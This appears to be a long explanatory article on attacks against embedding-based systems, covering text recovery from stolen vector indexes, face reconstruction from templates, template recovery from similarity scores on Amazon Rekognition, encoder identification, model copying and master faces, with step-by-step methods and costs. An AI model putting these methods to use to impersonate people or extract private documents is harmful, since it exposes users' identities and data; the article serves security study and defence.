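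On 2,000 test pages, text-recognition software found 47.4% of the original words in the redrawn pages and 45.0% of the "sensitive" tokens, defined as numbers, capitalised words and acronyms. Pages of the same kind share vocabulary, so Liu and colleagues compared this with returning the most similar page from the training data, which gave 23.4% of words and 14.6% of sensitive tokens. Without the index, the generator produced 0.1% of the words, so the generator alone does not account for the recovered text.

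The redrawn pages were also easy to match to their sources. When each was used as a search query, its source ranked first among 19,252 pages in 98.4% of cases. In one statistical table, chosen for illustration, the attack reproduced 59 of 60 numbers correctly and changed the other from 58 to −53. An attacker could not tell from the picture which number was wrong.

Two simple changes to the index differed greatly in how well they protected it. Pooling, which merges similar vectors, reduced word recovery to about 8% and the share of pages traced correctly to about 1%, while keeping at least 97.8% of search quality. Shuffling the vectors seemed as effective at first, with 8.4% of words recovered and 3.8% of pages traced. But each vector still contained information about its position, and a model trained to restore the order raised tracing to 93.5% and word recovery to 23.1%. Nobody adapted the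 attack to pooling in the same way, so pooling may also prove less effective against an adapted attack.

The results also depended on the encoder. With a second encoder, the attack still traced 70.2% of pages from the original index but recovered only 7.9% of words, less than using the most similar training page as the guess. Both encoders came from the same model family, so results for other families could differ.

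### Faces rebuilt from templates

A stolen face template raises a different concern, because the thief may want to log in as its owner. An image x̂ gets past the matching step whenever

cos(e(x̂), t) > τ

where t is the stored template and τ the threshold. Nothing in this condition requires x̂ to look like the person to a human. As the adversarial examples showed, images that look different to people can have similar embeddings.

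Mai, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, built NbNet, a network that reconstructs a face image from its template. Their attacker has a stolen template and can run the encoder, for instance by buying the same software, but has no photo of the victim. The attacker embeds a large collection of public and computer-generated faces, then trains the network to reproduce each face from its template. In training, each reconstruction is compared with the original face by pixels in one version and by more abstract visual features in another.

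The match threshold was set so that 0.1% of strangers would match. On LFW, a standard photo collection, 95.20% of the rebuilt faces matched the photo behind the stolen template, and 58.05% matched another photo of the same person. On a second collection, the rates were 73.76% and 38.39%.

The higher rate is relevant when a thief steals a template from a face login and attacks that same login, because the login compares the rebuilt face with the template it was rebuilt from. The lower rate is a better guide if the user has since enrolled again with a new photo, or if the thief attacks another service that uses the same encoder.

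Mai and colleagues fed the images directly to the encoder. A printed face would also have to match after being captured by a camera and pass any liveness check. NIST's limit for false matches is ten times stricter than this test's, which would make matching harder. But NbNet dates from 2017, and its success rates are a poor guide to what newer image generators can do. Vec2Face, which Morris and colleagues cite as another demonstration that faces can be rebuilt from embeddings, followed in 2020.

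In the Rekognition example, the integrator never receives templates, so a thief would have to steal them from AWS or recover them from similarity scores. Other face systems pass templates between companies or store them with the integrator. Those systems cannot protect templates the way websites protect passwords, by storing a scrambled version and checking for an exact match. Mai and colleagues point out that two photos of one person never give quite the same template, and standard scrambling turns a small difference into a completely different result.

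### Adding noise

The simplest protection for stored embeddings is to add random noise to each entry. Morris and colleagues replace the embedding e(x) with e(x) + λε, where ε holds independent random numbers with a variance of 1 and λ sets the strength of the noise. With λ = 0.01, search quality fell by 2%, while vec2text's BLEU score fell to 13% of its original value.

The arithmetic explains why noise hurts the attack more than the search. For an embedding with 768 entries and length 1, the noise has a total length of about 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28. The noisy embedding's similarity to the clean one is then about 0.96, and vec2text makes its last corrections at similarities above 0.99. A search only measures the noise in the direction of the query q:

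q · (e(x) + λε) = q · e(x) + λ(q · ε)

Since q has length 1, the last term has a standard deviation of 0.01, too small to reorder most results. At λ = 0.1, the noise is almost three times as long as the embedding, and the search fails too.

BLEU makes the protection look stronger than it is, because text with the right words in the wrong order scores low. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, applied noise at the same strength to ten datasets and also measured the overlap of single words. This overlap fell from 0.69–0.98 without noise to 0.36–0.44 with it. Some of the remaining matches are doubtless common words such as "the", but names and topics can also remain.

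The attack models in these tests were trained on clean embeddings, and training them on noisy ones might improve them. An integrator could also accidentally weaken the protection by rebuilding its index with fresh noise each time. A thief who collected 100 versions could average them and cut the noise to a tenth. At λ = 0.001, vec2text's BLEU score fell by only about 10%.

Rounding an embedding's entries has a similar effect to adding noise. Seputis and Langerak stored each entry in eight bits, which left search quality almost unchanged on five datasets. The recovered text's BLEU score fell from 36–63 to 16–27. But they did not retrain the attack on rounded embeddings, which an attacker could easily do.

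A thief who can use the same encoder can also embed "planned redundancies" and search the stolen store for similar entries. This reveals which entries concern redundancies, even if nobody can reconstruct a sentence. Noise strong enough to prevent this would also damage the integrator's own searches.

### Secret scaling and secret rotation

Another proposal is to multiply every embedding by a secret number c before storing it. Cosine similarity ignores length, so searches give the same results. Unfortunately, an attacker can ignore length too. For an embedding v of length 1 and a positive c,

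(c v) / ‖c v‖ = v

If the secret factor is 7, the face template from earlier, (0.48, 0.60, 0.64), is stored as (3.36, 4.20, 4.48). An attacker can divide this vector by its length, 7, to recover the original template without guessing the secret. A negative factor would only add a second possibility to try. Feng and colleagues therefore treat secret scaling as equivalent to no protection.

A secret rotation hides more. The integrator multiplies every stored embedding and every query by a secret matrix Q that turns the whole space without stretching it, which means QᵀQ = I. For any two embeddings a and b,

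(Qa) · (Qb) = aᵀQᵀQb = a · b

Suppose Q moves the last entry of each vector to the front. The template becomes (0.64, 0.48, 0.60), and the same user's new photo, (0.60, 0.48, 0.64), becomes (0.64, 0.60, 0.48). Their similarity is still 0.9856, so the matching step works as before. A rotation used in practice would mix all the entries.

Vec2text no longer works directly, because the thief cannot compare a guess's embedding with a rotated target. Nor can the thief search the store for "planned redundancies" without knowing the rotation Q. But rotation preserves every similarity between stored items, so the thief can still find duplicates, see that 400 passages form a tight group, and count how many others are close to any given one. A thief who learns what one passage says can then guess what its neighbours are about.

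A thief can also work out the rotation from known texts. Each text x that the thief can match to its stored vector v gives an equation, Qe(x) = v, in which only Q is unknown. For embeddings with 1,536 entries, 1,536 known texts with linearly independent embeddings determine Q exactly, and fewer can give a useful approximation. The known texts may be public manuals or standard contracts in a company's index, and a thief who can add documents to the index can supply more.

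Even without known texts, the thief may find Q from the shape of the data. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) aligns two different encoders with a linear map that is close to a rotation. The method groups each collection of embeddings into clusters, then pairs clusters across the collections when their similarities to the other clusters in their own collection follow the same pattern. It fits a rotation to these pairs and improves it by repeatedly matching nearby embeddings. Dar used about 60,000 embeddings, compared with two million for vec2vec, and ran the program on an ordinary processor.

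Dar did not test secret rotations, but they look like an easier case for the attacker, because a rotation preserves the similarities between texts exactly, whereas two different encoders agree on them only roughly. The thief would still need a collection of texts resembling the victim's, which may be hard to find for an unusual business. Some attacks don't require undoing the rotation. A rotated face template still matches itself perfectly, so a thief who can send templates straight to the matching step can use the stolen one as it is.

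## What similarity scores give away

An attacker without a stolen embedding may still be able to send inputs to the matching step and see its answers. A yes-or-no decision shows only whether the similarity was above the threshold. A numerical score also shows how close the attempt came. A ranked list without scores shows which stored items are nearer to the query, but not how near any of them is.

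The difference between what a score and a yes-or-no decision reveal is easiest to calculate for templates made of zeros and ones. Suppose a template has 100 bits and the system accepts up to 20 differences. If the system reports the number of differences, an attacker can recover the template in 101 queries by submitting any template, then flipping one bit at a time and checking whether the number falls. If the system answers only yes or no, a random guess succeeds about once in 1.8 billion attempts. *Exploit the Leak* (Durbet, Thiry-Atighehchi and colleagues, 2023) calculates such costs for several kinds of output. After a first acceptance, the attacker needs at most 140 more yes-or-no queries to recover this template exactly, so nearly all the protection comes from the difficulty of getting that first acceptance.

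A ranked list reveals little unless the attacker knows some of the stored items. An attacker who can add an entry with a known embedding b can learn from the list whether the query q is closer to the victim's template or to b. The similarity of q to b then acts as a threshold that the attacker can choose. Search services often return scores with the list anyway.

### Hill climbing

Hill climbing starts with any input, changes it slightly, keeps the change if the score rises and undoes it if not. Take the template from the face login, t = (0.48, 0.60, 0.64), and suppose the attacker can submit vectors directly:

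1. The vector (1, 0, 0) scores 0.48.
2. Adding 0.5 to the second entry and rescaling to length 1 gives (0.89, 0.45, 0), which scores 0.70. The attacker keeps the change.
3. Subtracting 0.5 from the third entry and rescaling lowers the score to 0.34. The attacker undoes the change.
4. Adding 0.5 instead raises the score to 0.91, which passes the threshold of 0.9.

With yes-or-no answers, the first three attempts would all have failed in the same way, and the attacker would not have known which change helped.

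Adler (2003) rebuilt face images from match scores alone by altering an image a little at each step. Encrypting the stored template did not prevent this, because the system still returned a correct score. The BioAPI consortium, which wrote a standard for biometric software, had recommended that systems return only rounded scores. An attacker then can't see a change that raises the score from 0.46 to 0.52, for example, because both round to 0.5.

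*Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data* (Adler, 2004) adapted the attack to rounded scores. *Vulnerabilities in biometric encryption systems*, also by Adler, reports that the attack still worked when one step of the rounded score corresponded to a 10% change in match confidence. Rounding hides a small change unless it moves the score across a rounding threshold. If an attacker finds an input whose true score is just below 0.45, a tiny improvement changes the rounded score from 0.4 to 0.5. Finding such inputs takes extra queries, so rounding slows the attack but doesn't stop it.

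Hill climbing needs many queries even with exact scores. The attack in *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) uses raw similarity scores to improve a face image and needs about 20,000 queries per face.

### Solving for the template

An attacker who knows the embeddings of the submitted inputs can use the scores far more efficiently. In the example, the attacker submits three perpendicular templates, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The scores, 0.48, 0.60 and 0.64, are the entries of t.

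The templates need not be perpendicular. If the rows of a matrix A are the submitted templates and s is the list of scores, then

A t = s

This is a set of linear equations whose unknowns are the d entries of t, so d linearly independent templates determine t exactly.

*Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026) compared the two methods on face templates with 512 entries. The system compared templates while they were encrypted and returned the squared distance between them. Solving equations took 513 queries, one more than for cosine similarity, and recovered the templates almost perfectly. Hill climbing took 4,000 queries and ended at an average squared distance of about 0.33 from the target. This was well below the system's limits of 0.97 to 1.44, so an imperfect template would have been enough to log in.

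With fewer scores than unknowns, the attacker has to guess the rest. Suppose the attacker has only the first two scores and sets the missing entry to zero. The result, (0.48, 0.60, 0), is the projection of t onto the two directions tested. Its similarity to t is

(0.48² + 0.60²) / √(0.48² + 0.60²) = √0.5904 ≈ 0.77

which fails a threshold of 0.9. In three dimensions the attacker could do better by using the fact that t has length 1. The missing entry must then be 0.64 or −0.64, and the attacker could try both. With 100 scores and 512 entries, this trick is of little use because the length alone leaves infinitely many possibilities.

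### One hundred scores against Amazon Rekognition

In August 2026, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, reported an attack of this kind on Amazon Rekognition. Their attacker can submit photos and see confidence scores but has no access to Rekognition's encoder or its embeddings. The attack therefore uses a public encoder as a stand-in:

1. Find the 100 directions in the stand-in's embedding space along which faces vary most, and generate a face image for each.
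2. Compare each image with the victim's enrolled photo on Rekognition and record the score.
3. Convert the scores to estimated cosine similarities, using a curve that earlier researchers fitted.
4. Solve for the victim's template in the stand-in's embedding space.
5. Generate a face image from that template and submit it.

The first of three sources of error is that the two embedding spaces differ, so a score from Rekognition is slightly different from the one the stand-in would give. If the three scores in the example were 0.68, 0.40 and 0.64, the rebuilt template would have a similarity of 0.96 to t instead of 1.

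The second is having too few directions, as with the two scores that gave 0.77. If face templates were spread evenly over all 512 dimensions, 100 directions would give a similarity of only about √(100/512) = 0.44. Well-chosen directions do better because faces vary more in some directions than in others.

The third is imperfect face reconstruction. An older image generator produced faces whose embeddings had an average similarity of about 0.88 to the intended templates. Even an attacker who knew the template exactly would typically miss a threshold of 0.9 using that generator.

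Kim and colleagues express this as a bound. Let y be the victim's template in the stand-in's space, ŷ the attacker's estimate and z the embedding of the final image. With A⁺ as the pseudoinverse of A, which gives the least-squares solution, and ε as the errors in the scores,

‖y − z‖ ≤ ‖A⁺ε‖ + ‖y − A⁺(s − ε)‖ + ‖ŷ − z‖

The terms on the right are the three errors, in the order above.

An earlier 100-query attack on an open-source system reached an average similarity of 0.33, below the system's threshold of about 0.52 at a false match rate of one in a million. Removing the attack's errors one at a time showed how much each one lowered the score. Giving the attacker the victim's own encoder raised the average to 0.46, perfect face reconstruction raised it to 0.53, and choosing the best 100 directions raised it to 0.64.

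The new attack reduces all three errors. Besides choosing better directions and training a better generator, the attacker has Rekognition compare the 100 probe images with each other. If S is the resulting matrix of similarities, the estimate becomes

ŷ = Aᵀ S⁻¹ s

which partly corrects for the differences between the two spaces. The table gives the share of people in the LFW photo collection whom the attack impersonated on Rekognition.

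| Attack | Threshold 80 | Threshold 90 | Threshold 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack, repeated | 21.1% | 9.3% | 0.3% |
| With correction and better directions | 99.7% | 98.2% | 56.1% |
| With the new face generator as well | 99.9% | 99.8% | 92.8% |

AWS recommends a threshold of 99 for law enforcement. On two other photo collections, the attack succeeded 95.2% and 96.9% of the time at that threshold. In iBeta's tests, even a threshold of 95 kept false matches between ordinary photos to about one in a million, so a threshold that rarely matches strangers by mistake gave little protection against the attack.

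On three open-source systems with a false match rate of one in a million, the attack's success rate ranged from 32.63% to 89.27%. The lowest of these rates was for an encoder that did not share the stand-in's design, training data or training method. Another encoder, designed to stay accurate at stricter thresholds, cut the success rate to 0.13%. The attacker used the same stand-in throughout, so a better-matched one might succeed more often.

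The 100 queries don't include comparisons among the probe images. There are 4,950 pairs, but the attacker needs to score them only once and can do so without the victim's photo. Rekognition's search function returns up to 4,096 scores per call, so scoring all the pairs takes 100 calls and costs about $0.10. The queries for each victim then cost another $0.10.

Kim and colleagues submitted their images digitally to the API and did not attack a deployed product, so an attacker would still have to get past cameras and liveness checks, as with faces rebuilt from stolen templates. The generated faces also looked little like the victims, which a guard might notice.

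### Scores or decisions

The attack on Rekognition needs a similarity score, so it does not work for someone at a building entrance who sees only whether the door opens. Kim and colleagues consider hiding scores the straightforward defence, but point out that insiders such as API developers can see the raw responses.

In the Rekognition login, the integrator receives the score too. The score may also end up in logs, and anyone with a stolen key to the vendor account may be able to request more scores. Scores are most useful to a thief whose key permits comparisons but not enrolment, or who does not want to leave an altered record by adding their own face to the collection. The attacker has to choose the images, so reading old logs is not enough for this attack.

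A vendor could apply the integrator's threshold itself and return only the decision. But the integrator could then no longer see scores drift after a model update or use them to choose a new threshold.

Decisions alone can still reveal a template if the attacker can make enough attempts. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, describe an attack on a matcher that accepts vectors and answers yes or no:

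1. Submit other people's templates until the matcher accepts one. On average, this takes 1/FMR attempts.
2. Move from the accepted vector in a random direction until the matcher rejects the result.
3. Test the point halfway between the accepted and rejected vectors, and keep halving the gap. After 20 steps, the attacker has a point b almost exactly on the boundary.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in other directions.

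Each boundary point gives an equation, b · t = τ, where τ is the threshold. This is as useful as a score, but it costs about 20 queries. For 512 entries and an FMR of 0.1%, the total is

1/0.001 + 20 × 512 = 11,240

In tests on two face encoders, the attack recovered at least 97.6% of templates with an error below 1% of the threshold. Adding a face-image generator, which rules out vectors that do not resemble real faces, reduced the number of queries to about 2,000.

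About 50 queries were enough when the system returned scores, but this figure probably does not apply to every encoder. Fifty equations can determine 512 entries only if the encoder's templates vary in about 50 directions. Kim and colleagues found that even the best 100 directions gave an average similarity of only 0.64.

In their earlier paper, Rahimi and colleagues also turned templates recovered from decisions into face images. The system the templates came from accepted at least 99% of these images. When the test used a different photo of the person and a different encoder, 34% to 80% were accepted, so a leak at one company could help someone attack another.

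These attacks need far more attempts than a normal login allows. About half of the answers in a halving search are rejections, so a limit on failed attempts would stop it early. The tests also used FMRs of 1% and 0.1%, which are 100 and 10 times NIST's limit. At an FMR of one in a million, an attacker without a photo of the victim would need a million attempts on average just to get the first acceptance.

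An attacker who doesn't care whose account opens can get the first acceptance more easily, because the chance of a false match grows with the number of people enrolled. *Untargeted Near-collision Attacks on Biometrics* (2023) studies such searches using only yes-or-no answers.

### Matchers that accept embeddings directly

Some systems compute the embedding on the user's device or buy it from one vendor, then send it to a matcher elsewhere. *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs* (Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar, 2020) gives two practical reasons for sending the embedding instead of the raw data: it can be much smaller than a photo, and it reveals less about the user.

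An attacker who can send vectors directly to a face matcher does not need a camera or a face, and can submit vectors that no real face produces. The false match rate covers only comparisons between real faces, so it may understate how often the matcher accepts other vectors. Whether it does depends on how the matcher decides that two vectors match.

Random vectors are a poor attack on cosine similarity, and a stranger's face is much more likely to match. In three dimensions, 5% of directions have a similarity above 0.9 to a given template. But with 512 dimensions, the similarity between a random direction and a template has a standard deviation of only 1/√512 ≈ 0.044, so even a threshold of 0.5 is about 11 standard deviations above the mean.

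A matcher is easier to fool if it computes only the dot product, which is enough when embeddings have length 1. An attacker could then submit (2, 2, 2), whose dot product with t is 3.44, far above the threshold of 0.9. A random vector, scaled up enough, would match about half of all users. The matcher can prevent this by rescaling every vector it receives to length 1.

Matchers that learn a separate classifier for each user can be much more vulnerable. Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar built 16 such systems, using four kinds of classifier on face, voice, walking and touchscreen data. They set each system to wrongly accept and wrongly reject at about the same rate, called the equal error rate, and submitted a million random vectors per user. In nine systems, the average acceptance rate for random vectors was higher than the equal error rate. The worst, a face system with an equal error rate of 3%, accepted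 78% of random vectors, so an attacker would have needed fewer than two attempts on average.

These classifiers had learned to separate one user's embeddings from other people's. Almost all of the embedding space contains neither, and training does not penalise a classifier for accepting vectors there. In a test on synthetic data, a plain cosine matcher accepted almost no random vectors, so the 78% figure does not apply to systems like the Rekognition login. But the newer experiments by Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman show that distance-based matchers are still vulnerable to carefully chosen vectors.

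Zhao and colleagues largely fixed the problem by adding random vectors to the training data as examples of impostors. This reduced the worst system's acceptance of random vectors from 78% to about zero and left its equal error rate at 3%. One face classifier also accepted 12% of pure-noise images sent through the normal face encoder, compared with an equal error rate of 5%. Adding random vectors to its training data did not help, and it then accepted 14% of the noise images. The rate fell to about zero only when the training data also included embeddings of noise images, and the equal error rate then rose to 7.5%.

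## Attackers who use the same vendor's public service

A login that locks an account after a few failures stops most attacks that need thousands of queries. But the limit only counts attempts on that login. If the product uses a vendor's public API, an attacker can open an account with the same vendor, prepare the attack there with as many queries as they can pay for, and send the product only the finished inputs.

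In a shared-component attack, the attacker prepares by experimenting on a component that the target also uses. The attacker first has to identify the component, for instance by working out that a login relies on Amazon Rekognition, and can then rent or copy it. Renting gives access to the same model the target uses, but the vendor charges for every query and could close a suspicious account. Copying, known as model extraction, means training another model to imitate the vendor's answers. The copy is only approximate, but the attacker can inspect its weights and query it for free without the vendor seeing the queries.

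### Finding the encoder behind an image service

In *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) identified the encoders inside image classifiers. Their attacker can send images to a service and see its answers, and can also query each encoder in a list of candidates. The attacker knows nothing about the classifier the developer trained on top of the encoder.

The method relies on the same fact that lets backdoors survive later training: a classifier cannot separate two images that have the same embedding.

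1. Choose ten ordinary photos.
2. For each candidate encoder, start from random pixels and adjust them until the candidate gives the result nearly the same embedding as one of the photos. Make five such images per photo, or 50 per candidate.
3. Send the photos and the artificial images to the service, and count how many artificial images get the same label as their photo.
4. If one candidate's count stands out, name that encoder. If none does, name nothing.

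Making the images takes a million queries per candidate, which Fu and colleagues price at about $100. The service receives far fewer queries, such as 300 artificial images and ten photos when there are six candidates.

The test covered 18 services, built from six encoders and three image collections. The attack identified the correct encoder for 16 of them and none for the other two. When the researchers removed the correct encoder from the list of candidates in six of these tests, the attack wrongly identified another encoder once.

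However, the rule for "standing out" is weak. A candidate's count must be 1.7 standard deviations above the average, and a single match can be enough. If one of six candidates has one match out of 50 and the others have none, that candidate scores 2.04, the highest score possible with six candidates. One of the 16 successes rested on a single image and, judging by the published counts, the wrong answer did too. An attacker would do better to send more images or require a larger gap between the counts.

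A service is easier to copy when the attacker knows which encoder it uses. After 50,000 queries, a copy built on the same encoder classified 91% of one collection's images correctly, compared with 77% for a copy built on a different one and 19% for a copy trained from scratch. For food photos, the figures were 63%, 30% and 2%.

Fu and colleagues also identified the image encoder in LLaVA, a public model that answers questions about pictures. They used that encoder to make images that looked like harmless mosaics to people but that LLaVA read as false medical information.

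### Finding the encoder behind a document search

The Embedding Inference Attack by Raelijohn and colleagues compares search results. The attacker sees which passages the product retrieves, but not their order or scores. The attacker also has a copy of the document collection, such as a set of public articles, and a list of candidate encoders that includes the one the product uses.

The attacker indexes the documents with every candidate, sends the product a question, and runs the same question through each index. If the product returns the set of passages A and a candidate returns B, their overlap is

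J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For example, if the product returns passages 1, 2 and 3 and the candidate returns 1, 2 and 4, then J = 2/4 = 0.5. Any value below 1 rules the candidate out. The attacker keeps asking questions until one candidate remains.

Raelijohn and colleagues tested 13 open encoders. With three passages per answer, 1,249 of 7,433 ordinary questions (17%) were each enough to tell all the encoders apart. With five passages, 61% were. All 33 odd inputs they tried also worked, including random strings, instructions such as "Short answer only" and questions about who developed the system. In AnythingLLM, an open-source document assistant, the language model refused to answer random strings, but the attacker could still see the retrieved passages.

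The strict elimination rule could fail if the integrator cuts its documents into different passages, because even the true encoder would then return different results. Raelijohn and colleagues did not test this, or any commercial encoders. They tested a minimum similarity score as a defence. A minimum of 0.6 stopped all 33 odd inputs and left only 194 of the ordinary questions effective. It did not affect search quality for one encoder, but for another it cut the share of relevant passages found from 54% to 2%.

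Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *The TellTail of Embeddings*, dropped the assumption that the true encoder is on the attacker's list. They tested 53 encoders, of which the attacker could use only 19, and counted "not on the list" as the right answer for the other 34. With ranked results, 20 ordinary queries were enough to give the right answer for all 53. With only the top three passages, unordered, the best method was right 94.3% of the time.

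Attackers could also identify encoders from the product's written answers alone. For each candidate encoder, the attacker takes a request to describe the retrieved text, adds an unrelated subject such as George Washington, and appends a string of 30 tokens. An optimiser chooses the string so that the candidate embeds the query close to passages about Harry Potter. If the product's answer is all about Harry Potter, the product probably uses that encoder. Strings with obvious Harry Potter words would work on many encoders, so the optimiser has to avoid those words and related ones.

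The attack took 190 queries and gave the right answer for 49 of the 53 encoders (92.5%). Always answering "not on my list" would have been right for 64% of them, but the attack made only four errors, so it must have correctly named at least 15 of the 19 listed encoders. The list included one of OpenAI's commercial encoders, and the attack also worked on Open WebUI, a popular document-search application.

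### Copying a hosted model

To copy a model, an attacker sends it many inputs and trains a new model to give the same outputs. The copy can be measured by its accuracy, which is the share of test inputs it gets right, or by its fidelity, which is the share on which it agrees with the original, including the original's mistakes. An attacker who wants to sell a rival service needs accuracy, while one who wants to practise attacks on the copy needs fidelity.

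In *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2023) copied commercial services that label facial expressions. On one set of photos, the copies' fidelity to the originals ranged from 63.5% for Amazon's service to 84.0% for Microsoft's.

An embedding API reveals more to someone copying the model, because each response contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, matched the search quality of commercial encoders from OpenAI and Cohere for less than $300. Matching search quality is enough for a rival search product, but it does not show that the copy reacts to small changes in a text as the original does. An attacker would need that similarity to use the copy for making adversarial examples.

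Vendors can make an encoder harder to copy by rounding its embeddings, setting their smaller entries to zero or adding carefully chosen noise. *BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which such a defence cut a copy's accuracy from 78.12% to 42.07%. The paper's own attack tries to undo these changes. The attacker applies known defences to their own encoders, then trains one network to recognise each defence and another to restore the original embeddings. The first network recognised defences more than 99% of the time, and the whole method raised the accuracy of copies by up to 24.63%. The attacker has to guess what kinds of defence a vendor might use, although the paper reports that the method also helped against defences the attacker had not prepared for.

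A vendor can also hide a watermark in its embeddings, a pattern that carries over to any copy and lets the vendor prove where the copy came from. Shetty removed two earlier watermarks in most tests by paraphrasing each text several times and averaging the embeddings. His own proposed watermark, which applies a secret linear transformation to every embedding, survived the paraphrasing. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* deals with thieves who rotate or rescale the copied embeddings to hide their origin. These methods help a vendor confront a competitor but don't help against an attacker who keeps the copy private.

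Rekognition never returns embeddings, so an attacker trying to copy the model would have only scores to learn from. Renting the service is simpler than copying the model for an attack on a face login.

### Master faces

A master face is a face image that matches many people. An attacker who has no photo of the account's owner can submit a few master faces instead of a few strangers' photos. *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020) describes how to make them in less than a day on an ordinary PC. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022) reports that, with some recognition systems of the time, a single master face matched more than 20% of the people in the LFW photo collection.

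Master faces are possible because templates are not spread evenly. Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* that master faces come from dense areas of the embedding space, where a template has many neighbours.

However, different encoders have different dense areas. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022) reports that when master faces made with one model were tested on another, they did about as well as ordinary strangers' faces. Researchers therefore came to regard the attack as harmless against modern systems, since an outsider would not have the target's encoder. Paik and colleagues challenged this view in 2026, pointing out that anyone can rent the encoder from its vendor.

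### Recovering templates from pairwise scores

Paik and colleagues assume an attacker who knows which face-recognition API a login uses and can make 5 to 30 attempts on an account, seeing only whether each one succeeds. The attacker does everything else through their own account with the vendor, using public photos. Unlike attacks that solve for a victim's template, this one needs no scores against the enrolled face.

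The attacker starts by having the API compare every pair in a set of k photos. After converting the scores to approximate cosine similarities, the attacker has a k × k table S. If the columns of A are the photos' unknown templates, then

S = AᵀA

This is called a Gram matrix. Standard methods can find a matrix L with LᵀL = S. It need not equal A, but it must be a rotated copy of it (possibly also mirrored):

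L = RA, where RᵀR = I

Suppose three photos have the templates from the earlier examples, (0.48, 0.60, 0.64), (0.60, 0.48, 0.64) and (0.8, 0, −0.6). The attacker sees only their similarities, which are 0.9856 for the first and second, 0 for the first and third, and 0.096 for the second and third. One solution puts the first template at (1, 0, 0), the second at about (0.99, 0.17, 0) and the third at about (0, 0.57, 0.82). These coordinates differ from the originals but keep the same angles between the templates.

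The attacker can then place any other photo in the same rotated space. If z is the photo's template and u the list of its similarities to the first k photos, then

Lᵀ(Rz) = AᵀRᵀRz = Aᵀz = u

so Rz = (Lᵀ)⁻¹u. The attacker never learns R and does not need it, because a rotation leaves all similarities unchanged. If k is smaller than the number of entries in a template, the attacker gets a projection of the template instead of the whole of it.

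Paik and colleagues applied this to photos of 93,431 people to look for a small set of points that together match as many people as possible. For Q attempts, they grouped the templates into 10 × Q clusters. They then picked the cluster centre that covered the most people, set those people aside, picked the centre that covered the most of the rest, and so on. This greedy method always covers at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the number of people that the best possible choice of Q centres from the same list would cover.

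Finally, the attacker turns these points into faces with an existing 100-query reconstruction attack. That attack requires similarities between each point and photos, which the attacker can compute for any photo from the rotated coordinates. This produces Q master faces made for that API.

For Rekognition, Paik and colleagues used k = 200. Enrolling the photos costs about $94, at $0.001 each. The nearly 19 million comparisons add only about $5 because Rekognition returns scores in batches. The attacker pays this roughly $100 once and can reuse the results for any number of targets.

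### The odds for one account and for many

The table compares the master faces with the same number of randomly chosen strangers' faces. ElasticFace is a public recognition model, and CASIA-WebFace is a collection of photos of 10,572 people.

| System and target photos | FMR | Attempts | Strangers' faces | Master faces | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace, LFW | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.054% | 0.441% | 8.17× |
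| ElasticFace, LFW | 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 0.008% | 0.076% | 9.50× |
| Rekognition, LFW | 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 0.007% | 0.046% | 6.57× |
| Rekognition, CASIA-WebFace | 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 0.332% | 1.039% | 3.13× |
| Rekognition, CASIA-WebFace | 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 0.045% | 0.153% | 3.40× |

In all tests of these two systems with 5 to 30 attempts, the master faces succeeded 2.03 to 8.17 times as often as strangers' faces at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, and 1.75 to 9.50 times as often at 1 in 100,000. The highest multiples came from ElasticFace, where the attack used more comparisons and an extra refinement step. For Rekognition, at a cost of $100, the multiples were 2.03 to 3.13 at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 and 1.75 to 6.57 at 1 in 100,000.

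The multiples at the stricter setting are imprecise because so few attempts succeeded. LFW has 13,233 photos, so 0.076% is at most ten of them. The lowest multiple, 1.75, is based on one or two people in CASIA-WebFace.

In absolute terms, the chance of getting into any one account remains small. At an FMR of 1 in 100,000, 30 independent attempts with strangers' faces succeed with a probability of

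1 − (1 − 0.00001)³⁰ ≈ 0.03%

and a 9.5-fold increase would raise that to just under 0.3%. In Paik and colleagues' experiments, master faces built from score queries reached at most 0.309% at this setting, and an attacker with full access to a public model reached 0.417% against that model. At 1 in 10,000, the limit that NIST sets, the faces built from score queries reached at most about 2.2%, and about 1.0% against Rekognition.

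An attacker who does not need a particular account can try the attack on many. At the rates in the last row of the table, 30 attempts on each of 100,000 accounts would open about 153 accounts with master faces, compared with 45 with strangers' faces. A limit on attempts per account does not prevent this. The integrator would have to notice the same few faces being tried on different accounts.

The building entrance is more exposed, because it compares each visitor with everyone enrolled. If a set of master faces matches a share ρ of people, the chance that it matches at least one of N employees is

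1 − (1 − ρ)ᴺ

if matches are independent. With 1,000 employees and the same row of the table, 30 strangers' faces would open the door about 36% of the time and 30 master faces about 78% of the time.

These calculations assume a lower threshold than the 95 that AWS suggests for identity checks. Paik and colleagues found that a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 corresponded to a Rekognition score of about 69, and 1 in 10,000 to 45. They did not test the master faces at 95, where success should be rarer.

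They also submitted the images digitally and did not attack any live product. Nguyen and colleagues found that their older master faces generally still worked when they simulated showing them to a camera, but a liveness check might still reject them. The new master faces look like white men even though they match women and people of other ethnicities, so a guard could catch some mismatches.

### One vendor behind many products

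A set of master faces made for Rekognition should work on any product that uses the same version of Rekognition for login. An attacker who spends $100 on the set can therefore target the accounts on all of these products, while each integrator sees only the failed logins on its own.

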